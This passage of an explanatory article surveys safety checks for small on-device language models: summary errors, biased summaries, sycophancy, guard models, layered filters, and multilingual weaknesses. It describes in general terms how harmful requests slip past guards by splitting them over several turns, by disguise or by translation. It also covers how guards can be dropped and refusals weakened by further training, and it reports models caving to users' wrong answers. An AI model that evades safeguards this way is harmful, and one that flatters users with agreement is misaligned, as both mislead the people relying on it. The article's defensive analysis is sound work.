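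A sentence about a darts champion contains nothing for a harm filter to flag. The Mangione summary mentions a shooting, but the accurate headlines on that story were about a killing, so a filter strict enough to block the false version would also have blocked many true ones. The problem was that the summary didn't match its source, and a classifier that reads only the summary can't detect the mismatch.

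Training for the task had not prevented the mistakes either. Apple had fine-tuned its models to summarize notifications, according to its 2024 technical report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Apple stopped the errors with a system-level safeguard, an operating-system rule that turned the feature off for a whole class of apps.

Apple restored the news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and kept them in the finished release. Users who turn them on see a warning in red, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." The warning leaves checking to readers, who have to open the article to do it. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported more strange summaries after the feature returned.

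### Biased summaries made of inoffensive sentences

The suspension never applied to personal messages or email. In February 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, an audit of how Apple's on-device model summarizes text. The researchers accessed the model through Apple's developer framework, so the notification feature, which has its own training, may behave somewhat differently.

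The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports a test that used 200 news stories, each in four versions that differed in the protagonist's ethnicity. Apple Intelligence summarized each version ten times. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time for white protagonists, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian ones.

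Each of those summaries could be accurate. The bias is a difference between rates that appears only when someone compares thousands of outputs, so no guard that reads one summary at a time can detect it.

Other errors do appear in single summaries. The researchers built more than 70,000 scenarios with two people in different occupations and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of the summaries, Apple's model assigned the pronoun to one of them, and about two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 further scenarios about other social groups, the model invented a connection 15% of the time. For example, one text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, without specifying which had tested positive, and the model attributed the positive test to the gay client.

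Google's Gemma3-1B, with a third as many parameters, invented connections in 6% of the same scenarios. Those connections matched stereotypes 59% of the time, compared with 72% for Apple's model. Over 900 scenarios, Gemma invented roughly 32 stereotyped connections and Apple's model roughly 97. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, so neither model would make this many mistakes with ordinary messages. But a phone model's small size evidently doesn't make results like Apple's unavoidable.

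### Categories that depend on current facts

A guard may be unable to judge even some of the harms its categories cover. Fedorov and colleagues warned that Meta's compressed Llama Guard may lack the current facts to judge defamation, intellectual property and elections. They recommend a more complex system for apps where these harms matter a great deal.

Suppose a phone assistant tells a voter that the polls close at 8 p.m. This is true in some states and false in others, so a guard model cannot tell from the text alone whether it is correct. The guard could flag every statement about voting hours, including the correct ones, or let them all through. To do better, it would need the official hours from the app so that it could check the statement against them.

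### Agreement with a user's mistakes

Language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, a behavior known as sycophancy. In a simulated tutoring test, *Check My Work?* (2025) found that OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano lost up to 15 percentage points of accuracy when the student mentioned an incorrect answer. The effects were generally much larger in each model's small version than in its full one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's unsupported wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average.

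Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training, which rewards answers that people like, so a lightly tuned generator that skips this training might be expected to avoid the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the base model through each later stage of training.

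They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each answer directly. Their measures are:

Lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

Push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

A model's lead is the natural log of the ratio between its probability of giving the right answer and its probability of giving the suggested wrong one. A suggestion can change the model's answer only if it reduces the lead to zero or below. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 10%, its lead is 2.1. At 98% and 0.5%, the lead is 5.3. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 3 would change the first model's answer but not the second's. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore just start with a large lead.

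Every base model already deferred somewhat to a suggestion in the same prompt as the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. When the user instead responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely, and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly.

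This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only this training gave in most often and preference training reduced the problem, but in the OLMo 2 family each further stage made it worse. A lightly tuned generator still has to learn to follow instructions, so leaving out later training does not prevent the behavior.

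Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models changed their answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception, changing only about a quarter of its most firmly held answers. These tests cover two-turn exchanges about multiple-choice questions, and a model that explains its reasoning might behave differently.

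Yao and colleagues also found that post-training multiplied the models' leads by about two to twenty. The released versions typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 89% or more, well above their accuracy. A model on a phone could therefore give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, and no harm category covers misplaced confidence.

A probe might catch some of this. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained detectors on the internal activations of four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The detectors were 74% to 85% accurate at recognizing sentences in which a model committed to a user's mistake. An app could then ask the model again without the user's guess. Like the safety probes described earlier, such a detector needs access to the generator's internals.

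### Replies to a person in distress

Almost every guard model includes self-harm among its harm categories, but a person whose message is flagged still needs a reply. The fixed refusal that suits a request for bomb instructions is a poor answer to someone who is thinking about suicide. In the app one sec, Apple's guardrails blocked the messages that the developer most wanted to answer.

SAFESHIELD handles this better by adding an instruction to the prompt when it detects a risk of self-harm. The generator still has to write a suitable reply, and models differ widely in how well they do this. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) gathered more than 2,000 messages from 12 public collections and had models respond under an expert-designed protocol. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano very rarely wrote a harmful reply, while gpt-4o-mini, also one of the company's smaller models, did so markedly more often. Both run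 on servers, but the contrast suggests that size alone doesn't determine how safely a model responds.

A second model might be able to check the reply, since a helpline number is easy to look for, at least in principle. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared two ways of checking mental-health conversations. One used Llama 3.3 70B to judge each conversation directly. The other extracted facts from each conversation and applied rules that clinicians had helped to write. The two methods reached the same final outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations.

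Much of the disagreement arose because the direct judge marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as still needing one. When the researchers asked the same model whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. Asking narrow factual questions seems much safer than asking for a general verdict. But the rules raised false crisis alarms at a rate of 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for the judge.

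These checks do not establish that a reply is kind or that it takes the person seriously. A developer can write "respond with empathy" into the system prompt, as Apple suggests, and a well-trained generator may follow the instruction. If the reply is still cold, a guard can at most replace it with a prepared message.

### Harm that builds over several turns

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), which tested a crisis filter on single messages, cautions that guardrails are known to fail more often in longer conversations. The same weakness affects ordinary harmful requests, because a user can break a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer, and combine the answers afterwards.

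Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the pattern precisely. Let g(t) be a guard's risk score for turn t alone, and G(t) a score that also takes account of the earlier turns. A harmful conversation shows this pattern when:

Highest g(t) < turn threshold, but highest G(t) ≥ conversation threshold

With both thresholds at 0.5, three turns might score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 on their own, while the conversation as a whole reaches 0.7.

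The CRA-Net detector tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the generator is refusing less often than before. The last signal would be of little use with a lightly tuned generator, which would comply from the start and so show little change in refusals.

Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net and two small guards on 972 conversations, each with three user turns. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; random guessing gives 0.5. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, CRA-Net 0.919, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 0.997.

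So a guard small enough for a phone may handle this case, as long as it reads the whole conversation. The near-perfect score is probably too good, however. The 750 harmful conversations came from a collection of deliberate attacks and the 222 harmless ones from ordinary chats that people had shared, so a guard could gain from differences in style. (The attack collection's own comparison conversations had only one user turn each, against three in the harmful ones, so counting turns would have given a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues chose ordinary chats that matched the harmful conversations in length.)

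Rereading the whole conversation at every turn also costs time, just as rechecking a growing response does.

### Checking an answer against its source

Guards can check for more than harm. IBM's Granite Guardian, which Alfarra and colleagues used as a second judge, can check groundedness, meaning whether a supplied document supports the text. The check covers contradictions, invented details and conclusions that go beyond the source.

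An example in IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* uses a short text about *Eat*, a film by Andy Warhol. Jonas Mekas, born on December 24, 1922, first showed the film on July 16, 1964. The answer being checked gives his birth date as the date of the showing. The guard flags this error, which a search for unfamiliar words would miss because every name and date in the answer appears in the source. Apple's summary of the Mangione story contains the same sort of mistake.

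IBM reports balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: unsupported texts that the guard flags and supported texts that it passes. Guessing would score 50%. The version of Granite Guardian released in April 2026 averages 76% across 11 test sets. The results vary a good deal:

| Test set | Kind of text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Steps of reasoning | 89% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries based on documents | 83% |
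| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 60% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Longer news summaries | 60% |

The figures for news are sobering. On the longer summaries, the new version does worse than its predecessor, which scored 67%.

Suppose 5% of notification summaries are mistaken, and the guard catches 76% of the mistaken ones and passes 76% of the accurate ones. Among 1,000 summaries, it would catch 38 of the 50 mistakes and also flag 228 accurate summaries. That would be far too many false alarms to justify simply blocking flagged summaries, but the phone still has the original notification and can show it instead. The false alarms would then mean a few seconds of extra reading for the user, which seems acceptable for removing three-quarters of the mistakes.

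Memory is a harder problem, because this guard has 8 billion parameters and takes up about 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, over five times as much as a 3-billion-parameter generator at 2 bits. An earlier version with 5 billion parameters averaged only 67%. IBM recommends its main models for assessment, monitoring and spot checks, and suggests a 38-million-parameter model where speed matters. That smaller model recognizes hate, abuse and profanity, so the developer is again limited to harm categories. IBM has also trained and tested the main models only in English.

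The generator on a phone could check its own answers. In SAFESHIELD, Qwen3-4B compares its answer with the passages the system retrieved. Zhou and colleagues found that this check correctly showed or blocked the answer in 96.0% of 200 tests. Without the passages, accuracy fell to 69.5%, mainly because the check blocked 34.0% of the answers instead of 5.5%. The questions had short factual answers, which are easier to verify than a headline.

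SAFESHIELD's results are much weaker when there is no source to check a response against. It then has the model answer several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of made-up content. In a test on 400 responses, 16% of them false, this method had an AUROC of 0.723 and an F1 of 43%. It beat the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried, but flagging every response would have given an F1 of 28%. The method also misses errors that the model repeats in every answer.

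### Checking a tool call before it runs

An assistant that can take actions may take a wrong one without writing anything harmful. In another of IBM's examples, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The assistant calls the right tool but labels the video's ID "video_id" instead of "aweme_id", the name in the tool's definition, so the call fails. Granite Guardian compares the call with the definition and the user's request, and flags the error.

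Ordinary code could catch that mistake, since it can check names and data types exactly. Apple's guided generation prevents many such errors. A guard is more useful when the call is valid but wrong, such as a message addressed to the wrong Anna or an alarm set for 7 p.m. when the user meant 7 a.m.

On IBM's test of tool calls, the April 2026 version has a balanced accuracy of 79%, up from 74%. It does no better when it writes out its reasoning first (78%). This accuracy is too low to let an assistant send money unsupervised, but the model could decide when the phone should ask the user to confirm. Code that refused any payment above a set amount would be more dependable and use almost no memory.

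### Writing another answer instead of blocking

When a system finds a fault in a draft, it can have the generator try again. Granite Guardian accepts criteria in plain language, so an app can check a draft against the app's own instructions. In IBM's example, a poem breaks the rule that each line must begin with a capital letter. On a test of multi-part instructions, the April 2026 version has 84% balanced accuracy, compared with 46% for its predecessor. It scores 71% on a test with looser instructions and labels supplied by people.

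The guard can also score several drafts and keep the best. On six sets of mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks, the answers Granite Guardian selected averaged 70.3%. Always picking the best draft would have given 81.5%, and other scoring models of up to 70 billion parameters reached at most 68.7%. IBM compares only selection methods, so the figures don't show how much selection improves on using the first draft.

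Some arithmetic shows when trying again is worthwhile. Let p be the share of the generator's drafts that are accurate, a the share of accurate drafts that the check passes, and b the share of inaccurate drafts that it passes. If the system keeps generating until a draft passes:

Share of displayed answers that are accurate = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Regeneration removes occasional errors much better than habitual ones. Suppose a check passes 76% of accurate drafts (a) and 24% of inaccurate ones (b), and the system rewrites each summary until a draft passes. If 95% of drafts are accurate, 98% of displayed summaries will be accurate, and the system will write 1.4 drafts on average. In the AI Forensics audit, only 23% of Apple's summaries of texts with ambiguous pronouns left the ambiguity in place. The same check would raise that share to 49%, at an average of 2.8 drafts, so about half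 of the displayed summaries would still be wrong. Both results rest on the generous assumption that each new draft is an independent attempt.

### What is left for training

A system needs something to check the text against and something better to show if the text fails. The behaviors in this section differ in what is available for each purpose.

| Behavior | What a check can compare the text with | What the system can do |
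|---|---|---|
| Mistaken summary | The original messages | Show the original |
| Wrong tool call | The tool's definition and the request | Ask the user to confirm |
| Harm built up over several turns | The whole conversation | Warn the user or end the exchange |
| Reply to distress with no helpline | A list of what the reply must contain | Add the number |
| Cold or clumsy reply to distress | Nothing exact | Show a prepared message |
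| False answer with no source | Other drafts by the same model | Admit uncertainty |
| Giving in to a mistaken user | The model's earlier answer | Ask again without the user's guess |
| Ethnicity mentioned unevenly | Thousands of other summaries | Nothing for a single summary |

The behaviors in the upper rows suit a system-level safeguard, although there is still limited evidence for one that fits on a phone. Those in the lower rows require the generator itself to behave better. Yao and colleagues list three properties that a model would need to handle disagreement well: it should keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, give more weight to credible sources, and be harder to persuade the more confident it is. Each property appeared in some of their models, but no model had all three, and the researchers couldn't tell which parts of the training were responsible.

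Refusal training that teaches a model to decline requests for weapons does not also teach it to correct a student or leave a pronoun ambiguous. A developer could omit most refusals, rely on a guard model for dangerous requests, and still train the generator on examples of accurate summaries, admitted doubt and polite disagreement. "Lightly tuned" should therefore mean trained on few refusals. A generator with little training overall will have faults that no list of harms describes.

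## Reliability under attack, in unfamiliar languages and after modification

A developer who doesn't train the generator to refuse most dangerous requests depends on the guard to stop them. The guard will miss some, especially those that differ from its training data, so the developer may add a second filter. The second filter helps only to the extent that it catches requests the guard misses.

### What a second filter adds

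Suppose two filters each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 20% of whatever passes the first, so 4% of harmful requests pass both. If the filters share all their blind spots, 20% pass both and the second filter adds nothing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a formula for the cases in between. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

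Share that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)]

Two filters that each miss 20% have a combined miss rate of 4% + 16% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the combined rate from 4% to 8%, and a correlation of 0.5 triples it to 12%.

False blocks add up across layers, and the total also depends on how correlated the filters' errors are. If two filters each block 5% of harmless requests, together they block 9.75% when their errors are independent, but only 5% when they flag the same requests. A second filter that nearly always agrees with the first therefore blocks few additional harmless requests, but it also catches few additional harmful ones.

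Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the correlation on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were dangerous and should have been blocked. Four large language models judged each action, and a separate rule layer compared its text with 174 patterns. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges from the same company each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected from independent errors. By the formula above, their correlation was about 0.43.

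Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

Equivalent layers = log(share that all layers miss) / log(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges together were equivalent to 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to about 2.1. Using a judge from a different company hardly helped, since pairs that included a DeepSeek model were equivalent to 1.3–1.4 layers.

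A filter's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it helped when combined with others. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing that three judges together had let through. The original rules added much more. On a phone nobody reviews doubtful cases, so an action referred to a human should count as a miss. By that count, summed over the four possible trios of judges, the original rules caught 86 of the trios' misses, while a fourth judge caught 22.

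This strengthens the case for Apple's word lists, crude as they are, because a list fails for different reasons than a model does. But a list covers only what its writers thought to include. Yang's rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections and 52.9% in a third, which covered subjects the rules did not address. The experiment also did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them.

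### Why similar guards share blind spots

Some shared failures happen because certain inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 71% of the association between pairs of safeguards other than the guard model disappeared after the researchers controlled for how readily the unprotected generator answered each harmful request. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

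Similar training probably adds to the problem. Meta's compressed guard, the HarmAug encoder and the desktop classifiers that Cruz Filho and colleagues tested were all trained on the verdicts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. If Llama Guard 3 classifies some kind of harmful request as safe, the guards trained on its verdicts tend to make the same mistake, so combining two of them helps little. Different companies may also train their guards on the same public datasets, including any wrong labels in them.

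No study seems to have measured this effect directly in small guards, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from more than 350 general models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared errors more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even from different developers, which suggests that better guards won't necessarily have more varied errors.

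A test of ten guards on 1,445 prompts points the same way (Young, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*). At least seven guards misjudged each of 291 prompts. If the guards had erred independently, each with its own error rates on harmful and harmless prompts, that number would have been only about 140. The difference could come from shared training, difficult prompts or both.

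### Guards on new prompts

Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections and wrote the other 145 for the study. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful purpose as ordinary professional work. The table shows six of the ten guards, and its last two columns cover both sets of prompts.

| Guard | Parameters | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
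|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 8.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 66.2% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 2.7% |

The drop from public to new prompts looks alarming, but part of it comes from the mix. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The larger Llama Guard seems to have caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so it did not really get worse. Qwen3Guard did, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to roughly 30% of the new ones. (These shares are approximate,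 because the paper's counts of prompts don't quite add up.)

Young suspects that Qwen3Guard's training data included some of the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder to label. One of Young's examples is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Anyone who wants to avoid being tricked could reasonably ask this, so a guard that lets it through hasn't clearly made a mistake.

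The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard had one of the smallest drops, but it flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts, so it probably caught some of the new harmful prompts by flagging indiscriminately. ShieldGemma's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template around the prompt, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only 1 percentage point. A developer who rewrites a guard's template should therefore test the guard again, even if the policy hasn't changed.

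Two of the larger guards sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labeling it, in 13.6% of responses from one and 11.1% from the other. Meta's compressed guard can't fail this way because it can produce only 20 different tokens, and an encoder can't because it writes no text. An app that reads only the probability of the first word avoids the problem with any guard.

Ilin and colleagues at Apple trained one version of their 300-million-parameter guard on three public datasets. Its F1 was 84.8% on WildGuard's test prompts, which resemble part of its training data, but 61.5% on OpenAI's moderation set, which was not in the training mix. Differences in policy may explain some of the gap, but an app with its own policy would face the same difficulty.

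Extra text can also change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the requests that guards had to check. Verdicts changed in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, averaging 10.9%. About 72% of the changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. A phone assistant that puts an email or a web page in the prompt creates the same conditions. The app could have the guard check the user's request and the document separately, but this would require a second pass.

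### Less common languages

Compression made Meta's small guard flag more harmless text in most of the non-English languages that Fedorov and colleagues tested. Those languages were mainly widely used ones, and rarer languages are a harder test. For *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate about 30,000 English prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of the unsafe prompts in English but 49.6% in the other languages. The 1-billion-parameter version caught about 45% both in English and in the other languages.

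The smaller guard's steady result does not show that it is robust. Only 36% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, the same share as in the whole test set, so it did no better than flagging prompts at random. The calculated share of harmless prompts it flagged was about 46%, while Meta measured 9% for the same guard in English, so the researchers may have run it incorrectly.

Shan and colleagues also trained their own guard by adding an adapter to a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model. It had an F1 of 98%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version had 97%. Both scores probably overstate how well the guards would perform in real use. The training examples came from the same translated collection as the test, and the safe and unsafe prompts came from different sources, so the guards may have learned to recognize the source. Still, the smaller version scored almost as well as the larger one, which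 suggests that a phone-sized guard could learn these languages if developers had enough suitable data.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of language more carefully. They took records of AI agents at work, containing 1,220 actions in total, and translated only the user's instruction. The rest of each record stayed in English, and the correct verdict stayed the same. They also made a trivial change to the spacing and subtracted the share of verdicts this changed from the share that translation changed.

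Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed an extra 1.5% of verdicts for French, 2.1% for German, 3.1% for Turkish, 4.2% for Swahili and 4.4% for Amharic. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. The largest loss was 7.4 percentage points, for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters instead tended to block more harmless actions, by up to 5 points.

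Some large errors don't show up in these averages. One guard with 7.6 billion parameters blocked 12% of the actions that followed an instruction in English and 92% when the same instruction was in Turkish. But the error rates of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 changed by at most 1.2 points in any language, so small guards aren't always this unstable. The text around the instruction stayed in English, so the experiment doesn't show how guards would handle a conversation entirely in Swahili or Amharic.

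*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, reports that every family of guards it examined scored highest in English. *CREST* (2025) proposes a way to cover more languages without labeled data in each. It sorts 100 languages into groups, translates safety data into one or two major languages from each group (13 in all), and trains an encoder on the result. A developer would still have to test the guard in the languages the app's customers use.

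Trained refusals don't always follow the same pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and 22 of them gave harmful answers more readily in English than in languages with little training data. If a guard is weakest in those languages and the generator's refusals are not, the two layers will fail on different requests, which is when a second layer is useful. Whether small open models behave this way is unknown.

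### Four decisions around one small model

A safeguard also needs the right information, and the system has to act on its verdict. In an October 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues describe SAFESHIELD, which they designed around four decisions.

| Decision | Question | How SAFESHIELD decides |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Should the request go any further? | A list of harmless phrasings, blocking patterns and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, an attack detector |
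| Routing | How should the system handle it? | Comparison with example requests, then a language model's classification |
| Evidence | Is there a good enough source for the answer? | A threshold for how well the retrieved passages match |
| Release | May the user see the answer? | A harm filter, a check of meaning, agreement among repeated answers and comparison with the passages |

The evidence decision supplies passages for the answer, and the release decision uses the same passages to check it. In the test mentioned earlier, the share of correct decisions to show or block an answer fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when the check didn't have the passages, mainly because the system blocked answers it should have shown. On 55 of the 200 questions, the system decided correctly only when the check had the passages, and on 2 only when it didn't.

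The answers that still reached users were about as faithful to the passages as before (95.5%, down from 95.8%). Withholding the passages therefore deprived users of many good answers but did not expose them to more bad ones. Without the passages, the small model that wrote the answer can check it only against its own knowledge, which still has any gaps that caused an error.

In a broader test of 600 scenarios, the complete system handled 83% correctly, including 42 of 45 harmless controls and 81% of harmful or adversarial requests. It did worst on harmful output, at 70%, which often required a judgment about social norms rather than the detection of an obviously dangerous instruction.

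Zhou and colleagues also wrote 107 disguised or translated harmful prompts. The system blocked 104 of them, including all 15 translated prompts, which covered five languages. With only 15 prompts, the true miss rate for translated prompts could still be nearly 20%, and the researchers call the test a diagnostic rather than a guarantee.

### Removing a guard and weakening refusals

These safeguards work only if the person running the model includes them, and someone who downloads an open model chooses the software around it. If the guard is a separate model, that person can run the generator alone, which takes no special skill. A guard can protect an app's users from the generator's mistakes and from harmful text in an email or web page, but it can't restrict a computer's owner who doesn't want it.

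Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so nobody can remove them by leaving out a file. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the weights can weaken the model's safety training by training it further. This takes more effort than omitting a guard, so refusals are a better deterrent to casual misuse. But once someone publishes a modified copy, other people can use it without repeating that work.

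Refusals can also weaken by accident. Fang and colleagues found that ordinary task training can weaken them, and Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that compressing a model can create new safety problems. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism, so weakening refusals of one kind of harm may also weaken refusals of others.

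A separate guard has the advantage that its weights stay the same when a developer retrains or compresses the generator, although the guard may then have more harmful answers to catch. Probes and guard adapters lack this advantage because they depend on the generator's internal states.

### What an operating-system interface changes

When a model is part of the operating system, apps exchange text with it without loading its weights. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) describes how any script on a Mac with macOS 27 can call Apple's model with a short command. Neither apps nor scripts get a copy of the model that they could run without the safeguards. Apple's permissive setting relaxes the checks outside the model for some tasks, and its adapter toolkit lets developers add trained weights, but Apple decides what both allow.

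This protection is weaker than a server's because the model's files are on the customer's own device. Apple's license forbids decompiling or reverse engineering its software, and the system's security restricts access to the files. Both make removal harder than with an open model, but still possible in principle.

An interface also can't stop an attack that works through the text itself. Researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, reported an attack that passed Apple's filters in 76 of 100 tests, and Apple released a fix in iOS 26.4. A vendor can distribute such a fix in a system update, but until a device is updated, every app on it that relies on those filters has the same weakness. With an open model, each developer has to learn of the problem and ship a new guard, and anyone who has removed the guard doesn't benefit.

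The interface controls only the vendor's own model. Someone with a suitable Mac can install an open model alongside Apple's and run it without a guard, so the interface does more to keep ordinary apps safe than to stop a determined person from getting harmful text. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can rely more on a guard, but one that publishes its model's weights has a stronger reason to train refusals for the most dangerous requests, because those refusals are the only safeguard that comes with every copy.
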